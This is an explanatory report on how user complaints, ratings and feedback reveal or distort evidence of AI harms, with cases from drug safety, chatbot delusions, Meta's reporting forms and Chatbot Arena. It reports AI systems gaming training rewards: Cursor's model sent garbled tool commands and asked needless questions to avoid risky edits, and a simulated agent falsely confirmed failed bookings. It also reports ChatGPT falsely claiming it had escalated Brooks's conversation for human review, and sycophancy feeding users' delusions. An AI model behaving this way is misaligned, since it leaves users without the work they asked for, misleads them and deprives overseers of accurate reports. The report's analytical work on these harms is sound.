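It is also unclear how model size affects these results. Williams and colleagues repeated the training with several of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in those too. Those models are small and old by the standards of 2026. A more capable model might resist the pressure better, or it might be better at identifying susceptible users. The researchers expected stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective, but their attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to test this.

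### Training on real users' reactions

Companies have since trained commercial models on user signals. OpenAI did so in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew because the model flattered users. Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will react to a message with a heart. Meta combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, heart reactions rose by as much as 28%, but the model also learned to sign off with affectionate goodbyes, which attract hearts but don't help users.

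*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trained its autocomplete model by rewarding suggestions that programmers accepted and penalising ones they rejected. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This benefits people who dislike interruptions, and a model is unlikely to get its code accepted through flattery.

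Cursor later did the same with Composer, a model that edits whole projects, and released new versions several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) reports that more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and that users sent fewer dissatisfied messages. It also describes two side effects. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which the model sent a garbled command to one of its tools, so the model learned to send garbled commands when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

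Like the simulated booking agent that talked about the weather, the model that asked needless questions avoided a bad score by avoiding the task. Cursor could see this because the number of edits fell sharply. An average would be much less likely to reveal a model that behaved badly with one user in fifty.

### Evidence that the effect is limited

Developers rarely train on raw clicks alone. They commonly combine a preference model, a reward model that learns from people's choices between answers, with other training, such as examples written to fit the company's principles. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also favoured answers that took over the user's judgement.

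They selected 360 invented conversations likely to draw out answers that took over the user's judgement, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The preference model then picked the best reply from increasingly large sets of these. If it favoured answers that took over the user's judgement, their share of the picks should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed. Training on this preference model would probably make such answers neither more nor less common, which is a milder result than the thumbs ratings alone would suggest.

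Some answers counted as disempowering look reasonable. In one conversation, a tired user with a deadline who hadn't eaten by early afternoon asked the assistant to decide what they should do next. The preference model gave 0.84 to an answer that told them to stop and eat, and −0.14 to one that gave the same advice but left the decision to the user. Many people would also prefer the first answer. Sharma and colleagues also found that their automatic grader sometimes judged apparently equivalent answers differently. Users who approve of an answer counted as disempowering may therefore sometimes be right.

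Developers can also train against sycophancy directly. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It studied the situations where this tended to happen and wrote artificial training conversations based on them. The resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance.

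### What a thumbs-down can teach

A thumbs-down often indicates a real fault. Crowdworkers agreed with most of the dislikes that users gave BlenderBot at its launch. Claude users who regretted their actions gave low ratings, which suggests that people object to a harm once they recognise it.

But a thumbs-down can teach a model the wrong behavior if nobody reads the conversation. In the booking experiment, simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted that the booking had failed. They were right to be unhappy because the tool was broken, and an engineer who read the complaint could have repaired it. Training could only change what the model told the user, and falsely confirming the booking earned a better rating than admitting the failure.

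## What does a sudden rise in complaints mean?

Complaints about a product can increase tenfold in a month even if the product has not changed. A surge has four common causes. The harm may have become more frequent, more people may be using the product, or people who are harmed may have become more willing to report it. The fourth cause is relabelling, in which people start to blame the product for an old experience they had put down to stress, illness or bad luck.

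The expected number of reports is N × h × r + F. More use raises N, more harm raises h, and more willingness to report raises r. Doubling any one of these doubles the number of true reports, so you can't tell from the total which one changed. Relabelling an old experience as a harm from the product raises r if the product did cause it, because r includes the step of tracing a harm to the product. Otherwise, it adds to the false reports, F.

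Notoriety bias, a term from drug safety, is a rise in reports caused by publicity about a harm rather than an increase in the harm itself. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to analysing reports of drug reactions, describes the bias as frequent in the past but says recent studies have downgraded its importance for detecting side effects. An analyst therefore needs evidence before attributing a surge in complaints to publicity.

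### New Zealand's thyroid tablets

In mid-2007, GlaxoSmithKline changed the inactive ingredients and appearance of the Eltroxin tablets it sold in New Zealand. The active ingredient, a hormone that an underactive thyroid gland fails to make, stayed the same. According to bpac, about 70,000 patients were taking Eltroxin. Pharmacies used up their old stock first, so some patients did not get the new tablets until early 2008.

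The national monitoring centre had received only 14 reports about the hormone since 1973. Its analysis, published by Medsafe as *The Eltroxin formulation change*, records 663 reports about the new tablets between October 2007 and the end of August 2008. All but 41 arrived after newspapers and television began covering patients' complaints around mid-June.

The 41 early reports matter because they came in at about five a month, up from one every two or three years. National press coverage can hardly explain that first rise, but the manufacturer's letters about the change may have made doctors and pharmacists quicker to suspect the tablets.

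Publicity clearly had a large effect afterwards. In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared symptom reports from the month before and the month after each of three television news stories.

| Television story | Median daily reports before | Median daily reports after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 |
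| Third | 12 | 15.5 |

The first two increases were statistically significant and the third was not. After the first story, the symptoms it mentioned increased the most. After the second, only the symptoms mentioned on television increased significantly.

Meanwhile, an independent laboratory tested the tablets and found that they contained the right amount of hormone, had no unexpected impurities, and dissolved properly, according to a government announcement in Scoop's *Media statement* (2008).

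In an earlier study of how well people absorbed the hormone, the manufacturer gave 36 healthy volunteers one dose of the new tablets and one dose of an older version, about five weeks apart. Regulators treat two medicines as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average blood levels lies between 80% and 125%. *Eltroxin Formulation Change*, an account by the drug regulator Medsafe, gives the results after subtracting the hormone that the volunteers produced naturally. The interval for total absorption was 82% to 98%, which meets the standard but suggests that the new tablets delivered slightly less hormone. The interval for the peak level was 77% to 89%, partly below the lower limit. Medsafe accepted this because the hormone stays in the body for days, which makes the peak unimportant.

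A test that compares averages can't rule out problems for individual patients, especially with a drug whose dose has to be exact. Specialists told Medsafe that many of the complaints were consistent with some patients absorbing less of the hormone. The reports gave this some support. Patients had improved after stopping the new tablets in 92 reports and had not in four, and in 30 the symptoms had come back when the patient took the tablets again. These patients knew which tablets they were taking, and people who expect a side effect can develop one for that reason alone (the nocebo effect). But expectation is unlikely to explain the 45 reports with blood tests that pointed to too little hormone.

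The monitoring centre acknowledged media attention might have influenced the reports but concluded that "a real issue is apparent". Faasse and colleagues concluded that television coverage can increase reporting, partly by naming symptoms. These conclusions are compatible. The new tablets probably caused problems for a minority of patients, and publicity greatly increased the number of reports.

### The same change in Israel

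The manufacturer changed Eltroxin tablets in Israel in February 2011. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, doctors and other health professionals began hearing about patients whose thyroid hormone was too low or too high, and about a few allergic reactions. They did not connect these problems with the tablets because they did not know the tablets had changed. Since nobody had yet made that link, fear of the new tablets is a poor explanation for the hormone imbalances. The fault was real, at least in that patients needed closer monitoring during the switch and nobody had told their doctors. The health ministry ordered the manufacturer to warn them.

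In 2008, Medsafe said that the countries it asked had seen no comparable rise. The Israeli investigation later found that similar changes in Denmark in 2006 and New Zealand in 2007 had led to hundreds of reports.

In both Israel and New Zealand, a chart of monthly complaints would show a rise after the new tablets arrived. An analyst could not tell from the timing alone that publicity had produced most of one rise and little or none of the other.

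Complaints can also surge after publicity about a real danger. In March 2021, German media reported a link between AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine and rare blood clots in the brain. *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* describes a surge in people with headaches coming to a hospital emergency room in Essen. Most of them presumably just had headaches, even though the vaccine did carry a rare risk of clots.

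### Reports of delusions linked to chatbots

During 2025, more and more people reported that long conversations with a chatbot had led them or a relative into delusions, such as believing they had made a great scientific discovery or awakened a conscious machine. Journalists called this "AI psychosis". The best-known public count of such cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that began with a handful of people chatting on Reddit (Michigan Public, 2026).

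*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites press reports from 2025 that the group had documented almost 300 cases. It also cites at least 14 linked deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. By March 2026, the group had collected stories from 22 countries, which included 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, according to a Guardian article quoted by Irish Tech News.

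The group's size is a poor measure of how common the harm is. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that its members include relatives and friends, and that it began vetting who could join after early trouble with trolls. It also hired its first employee, which may have helped it take in more people. Lawsuits give journalists more stories, and each story can lead more families to the group. The complaints to the Federal Trade Commission add little evidence, since only seven alleged that a chatbot had caused or worsened delusions, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

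In Danish medical records, the number of notes that mention chatbots and describe possible harm also rose over time. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched patients' notes for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". PsyPost reports that they found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that 38 of the patients had suffered possible harm, most often worsened delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness.

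*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, it found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Staff recorded 24 of these cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But a records search finds only cases in which somebody mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down, and clinicians who have read about AI psychosis are more likely to ask.

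Relabelling is especially hard to rule out for AI psychosis. If a man became manic while using ChatGPT all night, his doctor would probably have recorded only mania in 2023, but might also mention the chatbot in 2026. Most of the experts in JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* rejected AI psychosis as a separate diagnosis, although they took the clinical concerns seriously. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the evidence, notes that most reported cases lack a structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear whether the person was already ill. Relabelling alone would not change the total number of psychotic episodes, but a small real increase could also be hard to detect in a total large enough to be reliable.

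### Checks that separate publicity from harm

Analysts should count events by the date they occurred as well as the date they were reported. If publicity has prompted people to report old experiences, many of the new reports will describe events that preceded it. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student who believed he had found a way to protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. The case report appeared in August 2026, so a count by publication date would put the episode more than a year too late.

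Incident databases can have the same problem. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry for the Danish study of patients' notes, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), so a count of the monitor's entries is partly a count of publications. The Human Line Project's published totals don't include the dates of the episodes, so outsiders can't make this check. It would have been difficult for Eltroxin too, because 324 of the 576 reports that the monitoring centre had processed did not indicate how soon the symptoms began. Even with good dates, the counts for the most recent months will be too low, because some people harmed in those months have not come forward yet.

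If a fault in one chatbot caused the rise, reports about that chatbot should increase more than reports about its rivals. Publicity about chatbots in general should increase reports about all of them. In an AFP story carried by Daily Sabah, the Human Line Project's founder said that most of its 300 members had used ChatGPT, but that cases involving xAI's Grok had recently increased. ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot and the one most often in the news, so its large share is weak evidence of a fault in ChatGPT. The increase in Grok cases could reflect a problem with Grok, or publicity about ChatGPT could have prompted more reports about Grok. The same can happen with medicines, as when reports of muscle breakdown involving other statins followed the withdrawal of one statin, cerivastatin.

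A surge of vague reports is weaker evidence than a surge of reports an analyst can verify. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* explains that the international drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala uses a method that prioritises informative reports as well as unusual numbers of reports. For chatbots, the most useful detail is the transcript. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from 19 people's chat logs. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, though it had also been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year.

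*DelusionEval* (2026) turned the transcripts of 18 users into 677 test conversations and found that current chatbots still behaved in ways associated with delusional spirals. The behaviour people complained about is therefore real and reproducible. The transcripts don't show that it became more common, and nobody has published the share of reports that came with a transcript in 2025 and in 2026.

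A fall in the share of serious cases as complaints rise would suggest that people had become more willing to report. Publicity often brings in milder cases, because people with serious ones already had a strong reason to report. This check is less reliable for delusions, since the people harmed most may be unable to report until a relative reads about similar cases. The public totals also lack an earlier breakdown by severity to compare with the 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations.

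Combining sources would make year-to-year comparisons less reliable. More than 60% of the Human Line Project's members had no history of mental illness, whereas 25 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had a history of psychiatric medication. If more reports came from support groups one year and from hospitals the next, the typical case would seem to change even if the harm had not.

**Reports per active user.** The Vanderbilt records contain four cases from the roughly 17 months before GPT-4o's release and 24 from the 23 months after it, a more than fourfold rise in the monthly rate. But OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. This growth could explain the whole increase in cases, although worldwide figures are only a rough guide to use among patients in Tennessee.

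The number of people affected has very probably risen, because the risk per user would have had to fall several-fold to offset the growth in use. It is much less clear whether the risk per user rose. That risk may have been higher with GPT-4o, which did particularly badly in simulated long conversations that Bergson and colleagues cite. The later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional premises. Repeated random audits of conversations, using the same definitions each time, would be much better evidence than any of the public counts.

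### Mistaking a backlog for a scare

An analyst who knows about notoriety bias can wrongly dismiss a surge in complaints as the result of publicity when the publicity has uncovered existing harm. Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) think publicity uncovered such harm in the case of the drug Eltroxin. In *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, they argue that because most drug reactions go unreported, the media attention improved safety monitoring by encouraging patients to report.

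Suppose a product has harmed 1,000 people over two years and ten of them reported it. A newspaper then covers the story, and about 300 of the others report their harm within a month. All the new reports are true, though an analyst could easily conclude that the newspaper had started a panic. The ten earlier reports gave a far more misleading picture of the harm.

Dew and colleagues do not show how many of the Eltroxin reports described real reactions to the drug. More reporting can bring in both real reactions and symptoms with other causes. The Eltroxin reports concentrated on symptoms named on television, which suggests they included both.

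In September 2008, the government said that about 99% of patients continued to have no major problems with the new tablets, and that 800 people had reported side effects. Those 800 were about 1.1% of the 70,000 patients. The 99% therefore seems to include everyone who had not reported side effects, even any patients who were unwell but had not connected it with their tablets. Blood tests on a random sample of all patients would have given a much better estimate.

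## How does the design of a reporting channel change what is reported?

A company can change the number of complaints it receives by redesigning the form. A shorter form raises the reporting probability, r, so complaints increase even if the number of harms stays the same. The design also affects the mix of reports, because a menu makes some complaints easier to express than others and a long form puts off some people more than others.

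### Meta's forms for illegal content

The EU's Digital Services Act requires Meta to give Facebook and Instagram users a simple way to report illegal content. The European Commission preliminarily found that neither platform did so (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Commission thought Meta had added unnecessary steps and used deceptive design that could be "confusing and dissuading". RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules* reports that Meta disagreed that it had broken the law.

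The dispute over the forms ended on 30 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* reports that Meta has four months to carry out its promises, which are now legally binding. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) describes the main changes.

| Part of the process | Old design | New design |
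|---|---|---|
| Clicks to reach the reporting tool | 11 to 20 | 2 |
| Names and web addresses | The user enters them | Already filled in for logged-in users |
| Reason for the report | The user's own legal explanation | A choice of common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods |
| Warnings | Messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer first | None of these messages |

The Commission is still investigating Meta over other matters, including misleading advertising and disinformation.

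How much the shorter route raises the count depends on how many people give up at each click. The percentages below use two invented drop-out rates and assume that the same share of the remaining users gives up at each click.

| Users who give up at each click | Left after 2 clicks | Left after 11 clicks | Left after 20 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 80% | 67% |
| 10% | 81% | 31% | 12% |

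Cutting the clicks needed to file a report from 20 to two would raise the number of reports by 44% at the lower drop-out rate and nearly sevenfold at the higher one, even if the amount of illegal content on the platform stayed the same.

People give up at different rates. Someone who has lost their savings to a scam will click through more pages than someone who noticed a suspicious advert, so the new reports will probably include more minor cases and more from bystanders. The suggestion to see a lawyer probably deterred people who couldn't afford one more than people who could.

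The new categories will also affect the mix of problems reported. Users will be able to report a scam by choosing it from a list, but someone whose problem isn't listed may have to explain it or pick the nearest category. Meta has also agreed to separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks Meta's rules, so some reports may move from one total to the other.

An analyst who sees reports from EU users jump in spring 2027 should consider whether the new form caused the increase before concluding that Facebook has become more dangerous. Meta could measure the form's effect by randomly assigning users to the old or new form. Both groups would encounter illegal content at about the same rate, so if the new form produced three times as many true reports per user, r, the share of encounters that users report, would be three times as high. Analysts could then adjust the older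 counts for comparison, but they still wouldn't know the value of r under either form.

AI developers make similar choices when they design feedback menus. Frik and colleagues found that only some of these menus mention harm. If a menu offers "inaccurate" and "not relevant" but nothing about harm, a user who got dangerous advice may choose "inaccurate", and the company will count a safety problem as a quality problem.

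### Allan Brooks's reports to OpenAI

A report can also fail because the user sends it where no safety analyst will see it. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, used to ask ChatGPT questions such as whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog, he said in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. In May 2025, a question about pi led to about three weeks of conversation in which ChatGPT's responses convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. A response from Google's Gemini, which put the chance of his discoveries being real at close to zero, helped end the delusion.

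Brooks later sued OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* describes what he alleges happened when he tried to report the experience. With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler also studied the conversations, which ran to more than a million words.

Brooks asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI's Trust and Safety team. According to the complaint, ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he demanded proof, it told him the session had produced several critical flags and that the conversation was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". It also listed types of harm, including psychological harm and "false technical validation", as a real incident form might.

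ChatGPT had made all of this up. Adler explained that ChatGPT can't start a human review or tell whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*). He had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found ChatGPT so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability. OpenAI said it had not (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

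Users who can't find a report button may look for another way to complain. Falsely confirming that the safety team has their transcript can be worse than not having a button, because it leaves them little reason to look.

Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support address to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", offered full transcripts and warned that others might not be as lucky. The complaint alleges that he had to send several emails before a person replied. The support agent acknowledged that his experience went beyond ordinary errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

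Adler's account of the replies is less flattering to OpenAI. Nolan reports that he found them largely generic or misdirected, with advice on personalisation settings and no referral to the Trust and Safety team. According to Landymore, one message explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for Brooks. The two accounts are compatible, because a support agent can admit a serious failure to a customer without telling anyone who could investigate it. If Adler is right that nobody referred the case, Brooks's emails added nothing to OpenAI's safety data.

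OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the assistant's responses to people in distress. The statement Nolan quotes doesn't mention the support team.

OpenAI could also have found the problem without Brooks's help. Adler ran OpenAI's publicly available classifiers, which label messages automatically, on one of the long conversations. According to the complaint, the classifiers flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for excessive validation and 91% for affirming that Brooks was unique. The rates differed between conversations, and these figures don't show how often the classifiers would flag harmless chats.

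A simpler remedy would be to search for conversations in which users ask ChatGPT to report itself and send them to trained staff. According to Futurism, one of Adler's main recommendations is that companies stop misleading users about what their AI can do. ChatGPT could answer such requests with a link to a working report form.

### Reports that go to outsiders

While Brooks still believed in his discovery, ChatGPT urged him to warn the authorities about the discovery's security risks. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped him draft the emails, and that he contacted the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, among others. The emails were a sign that a chatbot was feeding someone's delusion, but because they were about encryption, an official could easily have dismissed them without learning that an AI product was involved.

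ChatGPT has also directed people to journalists. In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described Eugene Torres, an accountant whom ChatGPT had led to believe he was living in a false reality. After he challenged it, ChatGPT told him to alert OpenAI and the press, including Hill. Other people had sent similar messages to the newspaper's technology reporters after ChatGPT told them to reveal what they had supposedly uncovered.

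A newspaper reporter may investigate a user's message more thoroughly than a busy support agent would. But newspapers don't record every message in a common format, so nobody can reliably count the cases that reach them.

### When complaining becomes cheaper

AI can also make it easier to complain about other products. A chatbot can turn a few angry notes into a formal letter in seconds, which helps most when an organisation expects a long explanation.

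The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and 3.2 million in 2024, according to its annual reports. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed word choice in nearly 690,000 complaints to the bureau and estimated that about 18% of the text came from AI by late 2024.

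These figures suggest that AI could explain at most about two fifths of the increase of 1.5 million complaints. If 18% of the 2024 complaints involved AI, that would be about 580,000, and the limit assumes that none of those people would have complained without it. The real contribution is probably much smaller, since many of them would have written their own letters.

The limit isn't firm. Liang and colleagues could study only complaints whose text the bureau had published, and AI use may have been more common among the rest. Their method can also miss AI text that people have heavily edited. But more than four fifths of the 2024 complaints were about credit reporting. Making complaints easier to write should have increased those about mortgages and bank accounts as well, so most of the growth probably had a cause specific to credit reports.

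Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, had a similar surge in complaints. It received about 306,000 in the year to March 2025, about 50% more than the year before. Disputes about commission on car loans were a major cause, and paid representatives brought many of the cases. A rise in AI-written letters would be hard to detect in that total.

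In April 2025, the ombudsman began charging paid representatives £250 for each case beyond a free annual allowance. Such a fee can reduce the number of complaints, and a free chatbot can increase it, without any change in how lenders treat their customers.

AI makes complaints easier to write, which isn't necessarily bad for the evidence. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI use in areas where fewer people had a degree, so AI may help some people who would otherwise struggle to write a complaint. But it also makes independent complaints sound alike, so an analyst who treats similar wording as a sign of a coordinated campaign could discard true reports from people who used the same chatbot.

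### How one company can dominate a count

Companies file some reports themselves, so one company's methods can determine the total. American online services must report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. NCMEC received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

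Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent the great majority of the 2025 reports of AI-related abuse images. Amazon had scanned data it had gathered for training AI models and found matches with known abuse images. Its reports counted as AI-related because it found the images in training data, not because AI had made them. The number of reports therefore does not show that people were making vastly more abuse images with AI.

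Amazon said it had set its scan to err on the side of catching too much, which produced many false matches. NCMEC said the reports were of little use to the police because Amazon had not disclosed where the images came from. The total therefore depended heavily on one company's decision to scan its training data and on how close a match it required.

Analysts can reduce this problem by counting each sender's reports separately. For example, if Amazon sent 900,000 of one million reports in 2025 and none the year before, the total would have risen about fifteenfold from 67,000, but reports from everyone else would have risen by only about half. Either figure could be misleading by itself, since the other companies may also have changed how they search.

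### Public reporting routes in law

In March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, the advocacy group CAIDP asked the US Federal Trade Commission to make OpenAI provide an easier way to report AI incidents, according to Fortune (2023).

Two later laws created public reporting channels, though neither suits an ordinary complaint about a chatbot. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a national market surveillance authority. A person who has been harmed must therefore connect the harm to a legal duty, a requirement that also made Meta's old form hard to use.

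California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from both developers and the public. The term covers events such as a death or injury caused by losing control of an advanced model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Three weeks of delusion like Brooks's would almost certainly not qualify, so even a complete record of SB 53 reports would leave out most of the harms ChatGPT's users have complained about.

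## Can complaints and ratings be organised, faked or strategic?

People sometimes set out to raise the number of complaints. Some agree to complain together but believe everything they write. Others stand to gain from being believed, whether or not the complaint is true. A few invent the complaint or rating. An analyst can discard a report known to be invented, but can't discard one just because it was coordinated or self-interested.

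### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep the old model for paying customers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The protests resumed, and the host of a live podcast with Altman said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat, but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

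OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number could have been several times higher, since ChatGPT already had 800 million weekly users. The percentage understates demand because free users could not choose GPT-4o, according to a PC Mag passage quoted in APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault*. If one user in 20 was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

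Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts on X with the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, so counting each post as a separate person would overestimate the campaign's size about tenfold.

Wu used a language model to sort the posts by their demands, and a post could make more than one. Among posts with a specific demand, 42% called for OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, 46% called for it to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 21% called for it to stop or reverse changes to how the model behaved, including safety mechanisms and the practice of moving sensitive conversations to a different model. These percentages are approximate because Wu has only begun to check the sorting against human readers.

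That 21% is a problem for using complaints to measure harm, because a safeguard that worked as intended would have produced many of the same complaints as a fault would.

OpenAI says that feedback from users who liked GPT-4o's warmth shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

### Why a harmful system can have sincere defenders

GPT-4o was also the model behind most of the chats in the published logs of people drawn into delusional spirals. Its defenders may still have described their own experience accurately, because an assistant that readily agrees can comfort a lonely person and can also confirm the beliefs of someone who is becoming manic. Suppose that, of every 1,000 users, it comforts 100 and seriously harms two. The 100 could campaign to keep it, while the two might be in hospital. Even if all 102 spoke up, supporters would outnumber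 critics fifty to one, and OpenAI would still have to decide whether the comfort was worth the harm.

Users' attachment to a model may be part of the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This is plausible, but treating all affection for a product as a symptom of such tuning would be too convenient for its developer. One complaint to the Federal Trade Commission mentioned a psychiatrist's observation that a patient had improved with GPT-4o's help. That observation is better evidence than the user's enthusiasm or a stranger's diagnosis of that enthusiasm.

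### An investor's petition about Teslas

In December 2019, an investment adviser, Brian Sparks, petitioned the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to recall every Tesla Model S, Model X and Model 3. He argued that the cars could accelerate without the driver's command. Sparks held a short position in Tesla at the time, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims*, so he would profit if the share price fell.

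The petitioner's evidence was mostly other people's complaints. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) records that he eventually cited 232 incidents, including 203 crashes. His first letter listed 110 complaints. NHTSA opened its review four months later, and 70 of the complaints he cited came in during the first six weeks of that review. Publicity about the review probably prompted many of those 70.

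NHTSA looked at 217 crashes and set six aside as unrelated. For 118 of the 217, it had data from the car's log, crash recorder or camera. In 97% of the unintended-acceleration crashes with log data, the driver had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down. In 90%, the driver did not brake, and in the rest, braking began less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that the drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. About half of the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car.

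Sparks had also submitted a complaint about a car that moved with nobody in it, which seemed to rule out driver error. The log showed that the motors were off, and the car had been parked on a slope covered in fresh snow, so NHTSA concluded that it had most likely slid.

He also submitted a technical theory from Ronald Belt, who had analysed the crash-recorder report from one accident and argued that a faulty switch had made the brake pedal act as an accelerator. But a bug in Tesla's reporting software had reversed the sign of the acceleration, so Belt's data showed the car slowing down when it was speeding up. The recorded speed, the pedal position and the video all contradicted his theory.

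NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021 because it found no evidence of a fault in the cars and thought a recall order was unlikely. Sparks still called the rate of complaints "absurdly high", but he accepted the result, according to Automotive Report's *US safety agency rejects petition to recall Tesla vehicles*.

NHTSA rejected Sparks's 2019 petition, which claimed that Teslas accelerated by themselves. His bet against Tesla would have been a bad reason to reject it, because the logs could still have shown that he was right. Tesla also had money at stake, and it supplied much of the data. The data were persuasive because different records of the same crash could be compared, and in the crash that Belt analysed they agreed on almost everything. The finding is less secure for the 99 crashes without data.

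The owners who complained were probably sincere. A driver who presses the accelerator thinking it is the brake feels the car surge and would naturally blame the car. A later petitioner argued that Tesla's controls make this mistake more likely, which is different from claiming that the pedal is faulty. NHTSA denied that petition too.

### Manipulated votes in model rankings

Fabricated feedback is easiest to study in public rankings of AI models, because some of their operators publish the votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then gives each model a score. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

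P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The site calculates the scores that best fit all the votes. Many models have nearly equal scores, so a small change in the votes can reorder them.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated manipulation of the leaderboard using about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. Hundreds of dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 such votes, about 1% of the total, the better methods raised a model by roughly ten places under ideal conditions. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

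*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes. Each kind of manipulation could raise some model by 15 to 20 places, and combining two kinds raised one model by 45. Only nine models gained more than ten places from that combination. The number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Chatbot Arena's main ranking now has more than five million votes, so even a small gain there might take up to 100,000. Neither team tried to manipulate a live ranking, and their results don't show that anyone else has.

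Rankings can be fragile even when every vote is honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the most influential votes and found that removing 0.003% of all votes could change which model ranked first. A ranking based on expert judges and carefully chosen questions was notably more robust. A developer therefore has little reason to claim that its model is better because it ranked first rather than second, whoever cast the votes.

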